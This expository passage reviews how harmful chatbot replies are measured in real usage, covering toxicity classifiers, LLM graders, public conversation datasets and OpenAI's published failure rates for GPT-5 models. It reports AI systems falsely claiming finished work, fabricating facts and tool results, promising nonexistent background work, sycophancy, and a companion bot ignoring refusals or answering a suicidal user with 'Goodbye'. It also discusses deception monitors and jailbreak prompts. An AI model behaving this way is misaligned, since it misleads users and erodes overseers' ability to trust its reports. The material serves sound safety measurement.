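The audit also shows that comparisons between models can easily mislead. The share of conversations in which a user harassed the chatbot ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. The same classifier labelled every conversation, so a change of detector can't explain the gap. Users' first messages show that most of it comes from differences in who uses each model. Before the researchers removed duplicates, the rate of hostile first messages differed almost 36-fold between the highest and lowest models, but the lowest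 rate rested on just six flagged messages, so a few flags more or less could change that ratio greatly.

### Language models as graders

Many newer studies use an LLM grader, a language model that labels replies according to written criteria. The OpenAI labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M were based on one message at a time, but a grader can use the whole conversation, so it can recognize a vicious remark as dialogue in a story the user is writing. It can also apply a detailed policy, such as one that allows a chatbot to explain why an overdose is dangerous but not how to take one. And it can check for harms that involve no offensive language, such as a false claim to have finished a task.

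In an early test on 110 difficult messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, GPT-4 scored 0.71 when given a full description of the categories, about twice the score of OpenAI's classifier. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the classifier because its previous version had missed every toxic message in the test. Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero because it refused nearly all the grading tasks.

More recent results show that grading replies is still difficult. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators write 1,250 prompts, about two thirds of them harmful. The annotators also labeled the replies from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. A GPT-5 grader then judged each prompt and each reply for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, making 5,000 decisions each for prompts and replies.

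| GPT-5 grader | Truly harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging prompts | 17% | 82% | 92% |
| Judging replies | 2.9% | 23% | 48% |

The grader was 93% accurate on replies, below the 97% it would have scored by calling every reply safe. It flagged about 6% of replies as harmful, twice the true rate, yet missed more than half of the harmful ones. Its precision was lower on replies than on prompts partly because harm was rarer in replies. Rarity does not explain why recall also fell by almost half, since recall does not depend on how common harm is.

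These figures imply a specificity of about 95% on replies. At a true rate of 0.1%, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The grader would probably be more accurate on ordinary traffic, because a recipe or a spreadsheet formula contains little that could be mistaken for violence, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

Of the grader's 329 errors on replies, 233 were false alarms. The most common causes of error were educational or explanatory replies (155 errors) and words associated with harm in text that wasn't harmful (143). The grader often judged replies by their topic instead of by whether they were harmful. For example, a reply that tells a worried parent about the warning signs of self-harm may be exactly what the parent needs, even though it discusses self-harm. Conversely, a harmful reply, such as one recommending ten times the safe dose of a medicine, might contain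 no alarming words.

Some detectors flag certain topics by design. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three moderation models on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's flagged 2% of cases and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine tenths of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice whether or not the advice is good. The models gave nearly the same answers across five runs, so consistent results don't show that a detector is measuring harm.

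More detailed instructions do not reliably fix detector errors. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) studied how models moderate slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, so that the same word can be an insult or a friendly greeting. Adding definitions to the instructions improved some judgements and made others worse, often because the models repeated the definition instead of using the context. People also disagreed about many of these cases, which limits how well any grader could do.

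A grader can agree well with humans in a published test and still measure everyday rates poorly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had called an unsafe reply safe, so the paper concludes that its harm rates are slightly too low. That is reasonable for the paper's tests, in which unsafe replies are common. But humans judged only 88 of the 200 replies safe, far too few to show whether the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred or one in ten thousand. In ordinary traffic, that difference could determine whether the measured rate is too high or too low. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a κ of 0.74 between its graders and humans on final replies, but its sample of 80 items is also too small to settle this.

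Percentage agreement can also be high because one answer is very common. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader of harmful counselling agreed with human annotators 78% to 87% of the time, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the test dialogues were harmful, so a grader that called everything harmful would have agreed with the humans nearly as often. In everyday traffic most conversations are safe, so a grader that called everything safe would agree with humans almost perfectly.

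OpenAI measures harm in ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5 graders, which Williams and colleagues describe as validated but possibly imperfect. For GPT-5.4, the graders flagged unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. Their specificity on that traffic must have been at least 99.996%, or false alarms alone would have exceeded that rate. We can't work out from this rate how many of the flags were right, or how many harmful replies the graders missed.

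## Separating what users asked for from what they did not

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet wants to know what share of the messages that don't seek a harmful reply get one anyway. The closest estimate a detector can give is how often unflagged messages get flagged replies, but the published totals for the public datasets don't include this figure.

### How far the published totals narrow the rate

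For every 10,000 WildChat exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and the chatbot's reply, at least one of Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier flagged 1,046 messages and 658 replies. These totals don't show how many of the flagged replies followed the 8,954 unflagged messages. It could be none, since there were more flagged messages than flagged replies, or it could be all 658. The share of unflagged messages that received a flagged reply could therefore be anywhere from zero to 7.3% (658 / 8,954), which in the whole dataset is between zero and about 174,000 messages.

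The same calculation works for other published totals.

| Dataset and detector | Messages flagged | Replies flagged | Possible rate of flagged replies to unflagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, either detector | 10.46% | 6.58% | 0 to 7.3% |
| WildChat, OpenAI's classifier | 6.05% | 5.18% | 0 to 5.5% |
| WildChat, Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% | 0 to 4.3% |
| ShareGPT, OpenAI's classifier | 0.16% | 0.28% | 0.12% to 0.28% |
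| ShareChat, OpenAI's classifier | 2.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% to 3.3% |
| Grok conversations in ShareChat, OpenAI's classifier | 4.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% to 6.6% |

If a detector flags more replies than messages, some of the flagged replies must have followed unflagged messages. At least 2.4% of the unflagged messages to Grok therefore got a flagged reply. The lower limit on this share was also above zero for WildChat in April and May 2023, for the same reason. The range of possible shares for ShareGPT is narrow only because the classifier flagged so little of it.

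In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The prompts came from existing collections that had labelled them malicious or benign, and a language model judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the prompts were malicious, and 3.66% of the replies were harmful. From those totals alone, the rate of harmful replies to benign prompts could be anywhere from 0 to 7.8%. One more published number can be enough to replace such a range with an estimate.

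But Mishra and colleagues also report that the prompt's label and the reply's label disagreed for 49.54% of the pairs. If every harmful reply had followed a malicious prompt, they would have disagreed for about 49.31%. Moving one harmful reply from a malicious prompt to a benign one adds two disagreements, so the share of pairs with a harmful reply to a benign prompt must be about half of the 0.23-point difference. That is roughly 50 replies out of nearly 20,000, or 0.25%.

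The 0.25% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give harmful answers in ordinary use, because the judge counted a reply as harmful only if it complied with a malicious intent. An insult to a job applicant, for example, would not have counted. The 50 or so cases are probably malicious prompts with the wrong label, or mistakes by the judge. When two people checked the same 1,050 pairs, one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, a difference of about 5.5% of the pairs, which is far larger than the 0.25% rate.

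WildChat's public release includes the detectors' results for each message, so a researcher could pair every message with the reply that followed it and count directly, instead of calculating a range. This would replace the range of 0 to 7.3% with a single figure. It would then make sense to exclude exchanges in which the detectors had flagged an earlier message from the user, and to remove repeated text. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M audit by Zeng and colleagues, 37.4% of the flagged user turns exactly duplicated an earlier one. Finally, someone would have to read a random sample of the remaining flagged replies to see how many were harmful and unwanted. A few hundred would give a rough answer. No such figure appears to have been published for WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M.

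### Toxic messages and toxic replies go together

Indirect evidence suggests that the true figure for WildChat is well below 7.3%. *ShareChat* averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages in each conversation, and separately those of the chatbot's replies. It then compared the two averages across all the conversations on each service using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 on all five services, whichever detector was used, with ChatGPT the highest and Perplexity the lowest.

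The team concludes that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies. That is likely, but a conversation's average scores don't show who was toxic first, and a chatbot that swore first could produce the same correlation. In most conversations, the user and the chatbot also both score close to zero, where small differences may only reflect the topic. Pearson's correlation, which depends more on extreme scores, was just 0.30 for ChatGPT with Detoxify, though it was 0.53 with OpenAI's classifier.

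In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted almost 10,000 uses of seven prompts that users had copied from the internet to get round the chatbot's rules. Five of the seven produced a flagged reply more than 60% of the time.

In the test by Mishra and colleagues, about 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were harmless. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. Whether a prompt gets a harmful reply depends heavily on the model, as in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

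### Reading back to see who started it

Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, examined who was responsible for toxicity in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took the English conversations and removed those that scripts had probably produced. From the remaining 295,000, they randomly sampled 500 in which OpenAI's classifier gave at least one message a toxicity score of 0.25 or more. They found the most toxic message in each conversation and read everything before it to see what had led to it.

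In most cases the user had demanded the toxic content or strongly provoked it, for example by telling the chatbot to play a pirate who was allowed to insult him. Sometimes the user had only hinted at it. One person asked for names for a newsreel company covering the Battle of Midway, then for funnier ones, and the chatbot suggested "Sink the Japanese". The chatbot very rarely produced toxic content spontaneously. In one such case, a user asked for a dialogue that contained an anatomical word but specified that it should not be erotic, and the chatbot wrote one full of erotic elements. When the most toxic message was an angry outburst, it always came from the user, typically after the chatbot had refused a request or answered poorly.

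This is good evidence that users sought most of the toxic text in that dataset. It does not show how likely an innocent message is to get a toxic reply, because the researchers read only conversations that were already toxic. If 5% of all conversations were highly toxic, for instance, and the chatbot started the toxicity in 2% of those, then it would have done so in one conversation in 1,000 overall. The researchers also classified each conversation by its worst message alone. If a user demanded an obscene story and the chatbot later insulted him more mildly, the conversation would count as one in which the user started the toxicity.

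Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, may be different. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined roughly 800 user reports of sexual behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika. In 22.1% of them, users complained that the chatbot kept making advances despite their discomfort, in some cases after they had typed "no" or "stop". Another 13.2% described unwanted photo exchanges. These are clear examples of harm users did not ask for, but complaints alone cannot show how often it happens.

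Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They recorded when each side's messages first scored above 0.5 for a type of harm, and concluded that users overwhelmingly start it. Their counts support this only for the first message shown, where users led chatbots by 827 to 679 for harassment and by 674 to 383 for sexual content. In the second message, chatbots led by 780 to 529 for harassment and by 458 to 295 for sexual content. Many of those second messages may have been replies to a harmful first message, so they don't show that chatbots started it either. A typical screenshot had only five messages and could begin halfway through a conversation, so whatever led up to the first message is often missing.

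### What a flag on the user's message can get wrong

An unflagged message may still be a request for something harmful. The OpenAI labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M score each message separately, so "Tell me more" looks harmless even if the previous message asked for violent pornography. Role-play requests can also score low. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a user told the chatbot to be an arrogant young woman who enjoys bullying. That message scored 0.1 for toxicity, and the reply scored 0.6. A count based on flags could record this as a toxic reply to a harmless message, although the user had asked for that kind of reply.

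Classifiers also miss obvious requests for harmful content. Schneider and colleagues found a request for a graphic sexual story about a thirteen-year-old that a classifier had scored at zero. Users can also pressure a chatbot to drop its rules without using offensive words. Zeng and colleagues used word patterns to flag 31,755 user turns for hostility or pressure, and OpenAI's classifier flagged only 38.6% of those turns in any category. Many of the word-pattern flags were wrong, but most of the flagged attempts to override the rules were genuine.

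Treating every flagged message as a provocation is the opposite mistake. People paste in abusive text to have it translated, summarised or classified. In the sample Schneider and colleagues read, one user was building a toxicity detector and included insults as test cases. Another user, learning JavaScript, asked how to remove an element's "children" (the parts of the web page nested inside it), and the classifier scored the question as toxic.

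The mistake is much more serious when the user is in distress. In one example from Chu and colleagues, a user wrote that nobody would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night. The companion chatbot replied "Goodbye". A moderation classifier is supposed to flag the user's message for self-harm, but it would not flag the reply. The exchange would then be recorded as a harmless reply to a harmful message, even though a person in danger had received a terrible answer. Leaving out every exchange with a flagged message would remove this case.

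Users can also become abusive because the chatbot has already failed them. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues found that hostile language followed 3.16% of replies containing an apology and 1.66% of other replies. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of user messages containing swearing, insults or threats rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. The detector is noisy and these figures are not corrected for its errors, and the apology itself may not be what angers people. But a researcher who discarded every conversation containing abuse from the user would lose some in which a bad answer came first.

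A study overstates the rate of unsolicited harm when it misses users' requests for harmful content, and understates it when it discards conversations with distressed or frustrated users.

### Toxic replies to ordinary messages in 2022

Before ChatGPT, researchers could study this question with chatbots that imitated casual conversation. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) tested two freely downloadable models, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. They prompted the models with comments from four Reddit forums and the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for its toxicity, rather than with messages from chatbot users. They scored each comment and reply with Google's Perspective tool and counted anything at 0.5 or above as toxic.

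When given 4chan comments, BlenderBot-small gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic comment in 5.21% of all its exchanges, and TwitterBot did so in 2.68%. BlenderBot-small gave toxic replies to 7.3% of the non-toxic comments, and TwitterBot to 3.7%. This second rate was much lower for Reddit comments, between 0.5% and 1.7% depending on the forum and the model. Questions, and comments about race, gender or politics, seemed especially likely to get a toxic reply.

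Between 38% and 62% of the toxic replies in these tests were responses to non-toxic comments. Toxic comments were more likely to get a toxic reply, but there were far fewer of them. The same could be true in ordinary use, where most messages are harmless and even a small failure rate among them can produce a large share of all harmful answers.

The rates probably overstate what an ordinary user of those models would have seen, because few people would open a conversation with a comment from 4chan. Such a comment can be hateful even when it scores below Perspective's cut-off. The researchers tested only single replies, so they could not observe a conversation getting worse over time.

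Meta put a much larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online for real users in August 2022. At the launch, Meta (2022) reported that 0.16% of the chatbot's replies to people had been flagged as rude or inappropriate. A few days later, Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) put the share at 0.11%, or about 290 of the 260,000 messages on which a quarter of participants had given feedback. The technology site Input reported that participants had to promise not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, which should have reduced the number of offensive replies that users sought. But people on Twitter spent the opening weekend goading the chatbot, and Meta did not say how many of the flagged replies they had provoked.

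Since then, developers have trained chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, not just to imitate conversations like those on Reddit. This training probably explains much of why Schneider and colleagues found so little spontaneous toxicity in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although their method was different, so the rates can't be compared directly. Even in 2022, users marked 1.36% of BlenderBot 3's replies as nonsensical, about twelve times as many as they marked inappropriate.

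### Failures without an offensive word

OpenAI has looked for present-day failures by starting from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The models then checked whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and grouped similar cases. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

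Several of the cases that Sheahan describes are things that could happen to anybody:

- A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and instead of asking what the user meant, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data.
- A user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources. When the user objected, it insisted that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in their area.
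- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do such work. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry up, and it eventually admitted that it couldn't do what it had promised.

All three users received bad output they had not asked for, and a toxicity detector would have been unlikely to flag it.

In some of Sheahan's cases, users had asked for the help ChatGPT gave. In one, it gave a user increasingly forceful advice on how to make a girl cry, and in another it polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a scam. The search found these conversations because the users seemed upset. Looking for a worsening mood is therefore a useful first step, but it does not show whether the user asked for the harmful answer.

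It would also miss harm that pleases the user. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared user messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M according to how the user reacted to the reply. Messages that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and a closer look showed that users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request. Refusals do not seem to explain most of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of replies in every group and were about as common before a complaint as before praise.

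Sheahan gives the ratio between the two violation rates but not the rates themselves. Violations might have occurred in 2% of conversations with a worsening mood and 1% of the others, or in 20% and 10%. The ratio does show that a search based on mood could miss most violations. If the user's mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and those were exactly twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, a search limited to them would miss about nine tenths of the conversations with violations.

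## Rates OpenAI has measured in ChatGPT traffic

Sheahan published a ratio without the rates behind it. Williams and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published rates for 20 kinds of failure. They had a GPT-5 model grade replies from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI measured these rates mainly to test deployment simulation, a method that predicts an unreleased model's failure rates by having it answer messages from past conversations. OpenAI checked the predictions against the model's actual rates after release. Those rates are probably the best published estimate of how often a widely used chatbot breaks its developer's rules.

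### How OpenAI counted

All the conversations were with "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. About 200,000 conversations came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The GPT-5.4 conversations all date from two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after the model's release.

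The grader had separate instructions for each of the 20 categories. It labelled only the final reply, so the results are rates per reply, not per conversation or per user.

Eleven of the categories cover content that OpenAI's policies disallow. These are the rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Category | What it covers | Per 100,000 replies | About one reply in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual content that breaks OpenAI's policy | 110.2 | 900 |
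| Harassment | Abuse, hostility or threats towards a person or group | 63.4 | 1,600 |
| Hate | Abuse of groups such as races or religions | 39.0 | 2,600 |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot | 32.1 | 3,100 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about violent crime | 15.9 | 6,300 |
| Violence | Graphic descriptions of injury | 13.7 | 7,300 |
| Sexual content about minors | Disallowed sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 8,100 |
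| Non-violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about other crime | 11.4 | 8,800 |
| Mental health | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 19,000 |
| Extremism | Praise, propaganda or help for extremist causes | 4.6 | 22,000 |
| Self-harm | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 27,000 |

One reply can fall into several categories, and Williams and colleagues don't report how many replies the grader flagged for disallowed content at least once. The share must be between 0.11% of replies, if every flagged reply was in the largest category, sexual content, and 0.31%, the sum of all eleven categories, if none was in more than one. That is between about one reply in 900 and one in 320.

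The true total is probably nearer the upper limit, because a reply that encourages someone to depend on a chatbot is rarely also extremist propaganda. Some categories must overlap, though. OpenAI later cited overlap as its reason for merging its separate tests for hate and harassment.

The rates for the rarest categories are based on very few replies. A self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means about 26 replies out of 700,000, and chance alone could easily have put the rate anywhere between about 2.4 and 5.4. The rate for sexual content is based on about 770 replies, so its margin is only about 7% in either direction. These margins don't include the grader's mistakes, which could be larger.

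### Misleading replies

Eight more categories cover ways of misleading the user or putting off the task. Here the table gives rates for two models.

| Category | What the model does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
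| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claimed experiences | Claims to have done or owned things in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
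| Confirmation hacking | Asks needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claimed background work | Tells the user it is working in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |

(The remaining category, in which the model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested, concerns text that isn't part of the reply.)

For GPT-5.4, the eight categories together cover between 0.32% of replies, if they overlap completely, and 1.13%, if they don't overlap. Both limits are at least about three times the corresponding limits for disallowed content. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work is therefore probably more likely to get a false report that a task is finished than an insult. The harm varies widely. Calculator hacking does little harm when the user still gets the right sum, but an invented search result may do a lot of harm to someone who relies on it.

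The grader reads the model's reasoning as well as its reply, and it should flag a false statement under "fabricated facts" only if the reasoning shows that the model had grounds to think it false. If ChatGPT confidently gives the wrong date for a treaty, that doesn't count. None of the 20 categories covers wrong medical or legal advice, so ChatGPT could give a patient a dangerous answer about a drug dose without adding to these rates.

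The rate for fabricated facts is the highest of all 20, but it may also be one of the least reliable. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports it publishes with new models, that its grader for this category has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of its flags are wrong. The grader could also easily miss cases where a model misled a user without leaving any sign of it in its reasoning.

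### Why the rates look so much lower than WildChat's

Detectors flagged between 5% and 7% of the replies in WildChat, which is 17 to 60 times the rate of disallowed content for GPT-5.4. Newer training probably accounts for part of the difference, since the models changed from GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. But the users also changed, from WildChat's anonymous visitors, who often wanted fiction, to people using ChatGPT itself, so the ratio doesn't measure how much safer chatbots became between 2023 and 2026.

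The definition of a harmful reply may matter just as much. OpenAI's moderation classifier scores text for sexual, violent or hateful content, while the GPT-5 grader checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policies. A love scene in a novel could be sexual but still allowed. If OpenAI relaxed its policy on erotica, the grader's measured rate would fall even if ChatGPT's replies stayed the same.

Running the old classifier on the new conversations would show how much of the gap comes from the definition. Williams and colleagues don't report doing this. Without that test, the two sets of figures can't be used to calculate a trend.

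### How the rates moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

Comparisons within the OpenAI paper are more reliable because Williams and colleagues used the same categories for all four models. They give rates for every model in nine of the eleven disallowed categories.

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
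| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content about minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The nine rates add up to 195 flags per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 and 274 for GPT-5.4, a rise of about 40%. Sexual content, harassment and hate account for most of the increase. Sexual content about minors became five times as common, though it remained rare. Help with violent wrongdoing fell by more than half, and help with non-violent wrongdoing fell by almost two thirds.

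The rate for emotional reliance rose from 12.6 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. Between the same two models, lying about tools more than tripled, while confirmation hacking fell by about 60%. With changes in both directions, it is hard to say that ChatGPT became safer or more dangerous overall.

GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 must come from a larger sample than the 200,000 replies listed for that model, because a single flagged reply among 200,000 would already give a rate of 0.5. This mismatch makes the apparent 46-fold increase in extremism from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 doubtful.

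Even the larger changes may not be due to the models. When Williams and colleagues calculated the rates week by week, the rate in the typical category varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The change between models was greater only in the categories with the largest movements. They left out GPT-5.4 because they had too few weeks of data for it.

These swings could have several causes. OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT while a model is in use, for example by rewriting the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. People's questions also change with the news and, presumably, the school year. Hate went from 38.0 to 17.8 and back up to 39.0 in about four months, which could reflect changes in the models, the instructions, the questions or all three. GPT-5.4's rates cover two weeks in March, and they might have been noticeably different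 in another two weeks.

### Who is missing from the sample

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people whose settings allow OpenAI to use them for improving its models. They left out:

- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that people don't want to keep
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products
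- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees.

These exclusions could push the rates in different directions. Someone with an embarrassing or frightening question has good reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing, so the sample may contain too few conversations about sex, crime or distress. Adding Enterprise customers would probably lower the rate of disallowed content, because people are less likely to ask for erotica on an account their employer provides. The sample also leaves out the API, so it has no conversations from companion apps or customer-service bots built on OpenAI's models. It can't be used to judge how well ChatGPT handles a photograph of a rash or an uploaded contract.

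The restriction to Thinking models may matter most. ChatGPT also has faster models and settings that reason little or not at all before replying. OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings because they account for "the vast majority of usage", according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on an August update to ChatGPT. The June paper's rates therefore probably describe a minority of the replies people receive.

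Some evidence suggests that the faster models do worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's rules. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, the fast GPT-5 model gave an unsafe reply 6.6% of the time and the Thinking model 0.5%. These are not everyday rates, and the gap on ordinary questions may be much smaller. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, also reports that the fast version refused fewer requests for sexualised text than before. OpenAI added other safeguards to ChatGPT to compensate.

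### Whether the user asked for it

Most of the categories don't separate output that users asked for from output they didn't, which is an even bigger gap for someone who never seeks out harmful content. The rate for sexual content, for instance, combines erotica that users requested with any that they didn't.

The definitions allow a rough division of the flags into solicited and unsolicited. The two wrongdoing categories, which are solicited by definition, account for 27.3 flags per 100,000 replies. Few people would ask a chatbot to make them dependent on it or to feed their paranoia, so most of the 37.3 flags for emotional reliance and mental health are probably unsolicited, though a user might have asked the chatbot to play a possessive lover. The other seven categories account for 246.9 flags, about four fifths of the total, and these could be almost entirely solicited or largely unsolicited.

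If all the emotional-reliance flags were unsolicited, between 0.03% and 0.28% of GPT-5.4's replies contained unsolicited disallowed content. The upper figure assumes that nobody asked for any of the sexual, hateful or violent material. A rate towards the lower end seems more likely, because users in LMSYS-Chat-1M had often demanded the toxic text they received, although those were different users talking to different models in 2023.

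OpenAI could help narrow the range by having the same grader also judge whether the user had requested or provoked each flagged reply. The GPT-5.4 sample has roughly 2,000 flags, so people could check a good share of those judgements by hand.

The misleading replies are much easier to classify as solicited or unsolicited. Hardly anyone asks to be told falsely that a task is finished, or wants an invented search result. A user might ask the chatbot to claim experiences, though, for example by playing a sailor and describing a voyage. Excluding claimed experiences, the rate of misleading replies is still between 0.32% and 1.10%, and nearly all of those replies are probably unsolicited.

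### Deception, flattery and factual errors in the system cards

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had an automatic monitor read the reasoning of two models on a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of replies from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% of replies from a nearly final version of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI notes that some of the deception was relatively minor. In one category, GPT-5 decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to, often when there were no relevant sources.

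On a separate test set, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. If those figures held for ordinary traffic, the misses and false alarms would almost cancel out, and GPT-5's true rate of deception would be about 2.0%. But precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test set was deceptive. If it was half, the monitor wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest replies in the test. It can't be doing that in ordinary traffic, where it flags only 2.1% of all replies. The test conversations would then have to be much harder to judge than ordinary ones, and we couldn't use the test to work out how many of the flags in ordinary traffic were right.

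For GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI reports a deception rate of 1.6%, well below GPT-5.1's and slightly below GPT-5's. The figure comes from pre-release trials in which some ChatGPT users received replies from the new model. In the later paper by Williams and colleagues, the same model's rates for eight categories of misleading reply add up to at most 0.95%. So OpenAI's estimates for one model differ by a factor of at least 1.7. The two estimates come from different traffic, and the monitor for the system card may have used broader definitions. A difference of that size between two models in two documents wouldn't be good evidence that one was more honest.

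OpenAI has reported how much sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, fell between models, but not how often it occurs. In May 2025 the company explained that it had withdrawn a new version of GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because that version had become sycophantic. Later, in early trials with real users, the fast GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than the most recent GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI based these figures on a random sample of replies and called them preliminary.

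The drop is large and, unlike the June paper's rates, is for a fast model. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how much sycophancy remained. The same card gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations, 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast GPT-5 model. We can't use these scores to fill in the missing rate, because OpenAI chose messages that could draw out a sycophantic reply.

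The cards also cover ordinary factual errors, which the 20 categories leave out. OpenAI had models answer prompts that resembled real ChatGPT use and had a grader with web access check the claims. Replies with at least one major error were 44% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, and 78% less common with GPT-5 Thinking than with o3. People who checked the grader's work agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader was catching more errors than the people were, but disagreement on a quarter of claims is still high.

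OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing has an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, which include law, finance and current events but not medicine. The rate appears to be the share of claims that are wrong, not the share of replies that contain an error. If a reply made 20 separate claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, it would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

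### Forecasts for newer models

OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, gives newer figures for ChatGPT, but they are forecasts. To make them, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, write a new final reply to each, and graded the new replies.

The forecast for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000 replies. Disallowed sexual content was forecast to rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, and bad replies about mental health were forecast to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found no other significant changes in disallowed content. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories at once. With about ten categories, chance would be expected to produce one such change.

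OpenAI expected misleading replies that concealed uncertainty to fall by 10% and those that misrepresented work to fall by about 30%. Calculator hacking did not appear.

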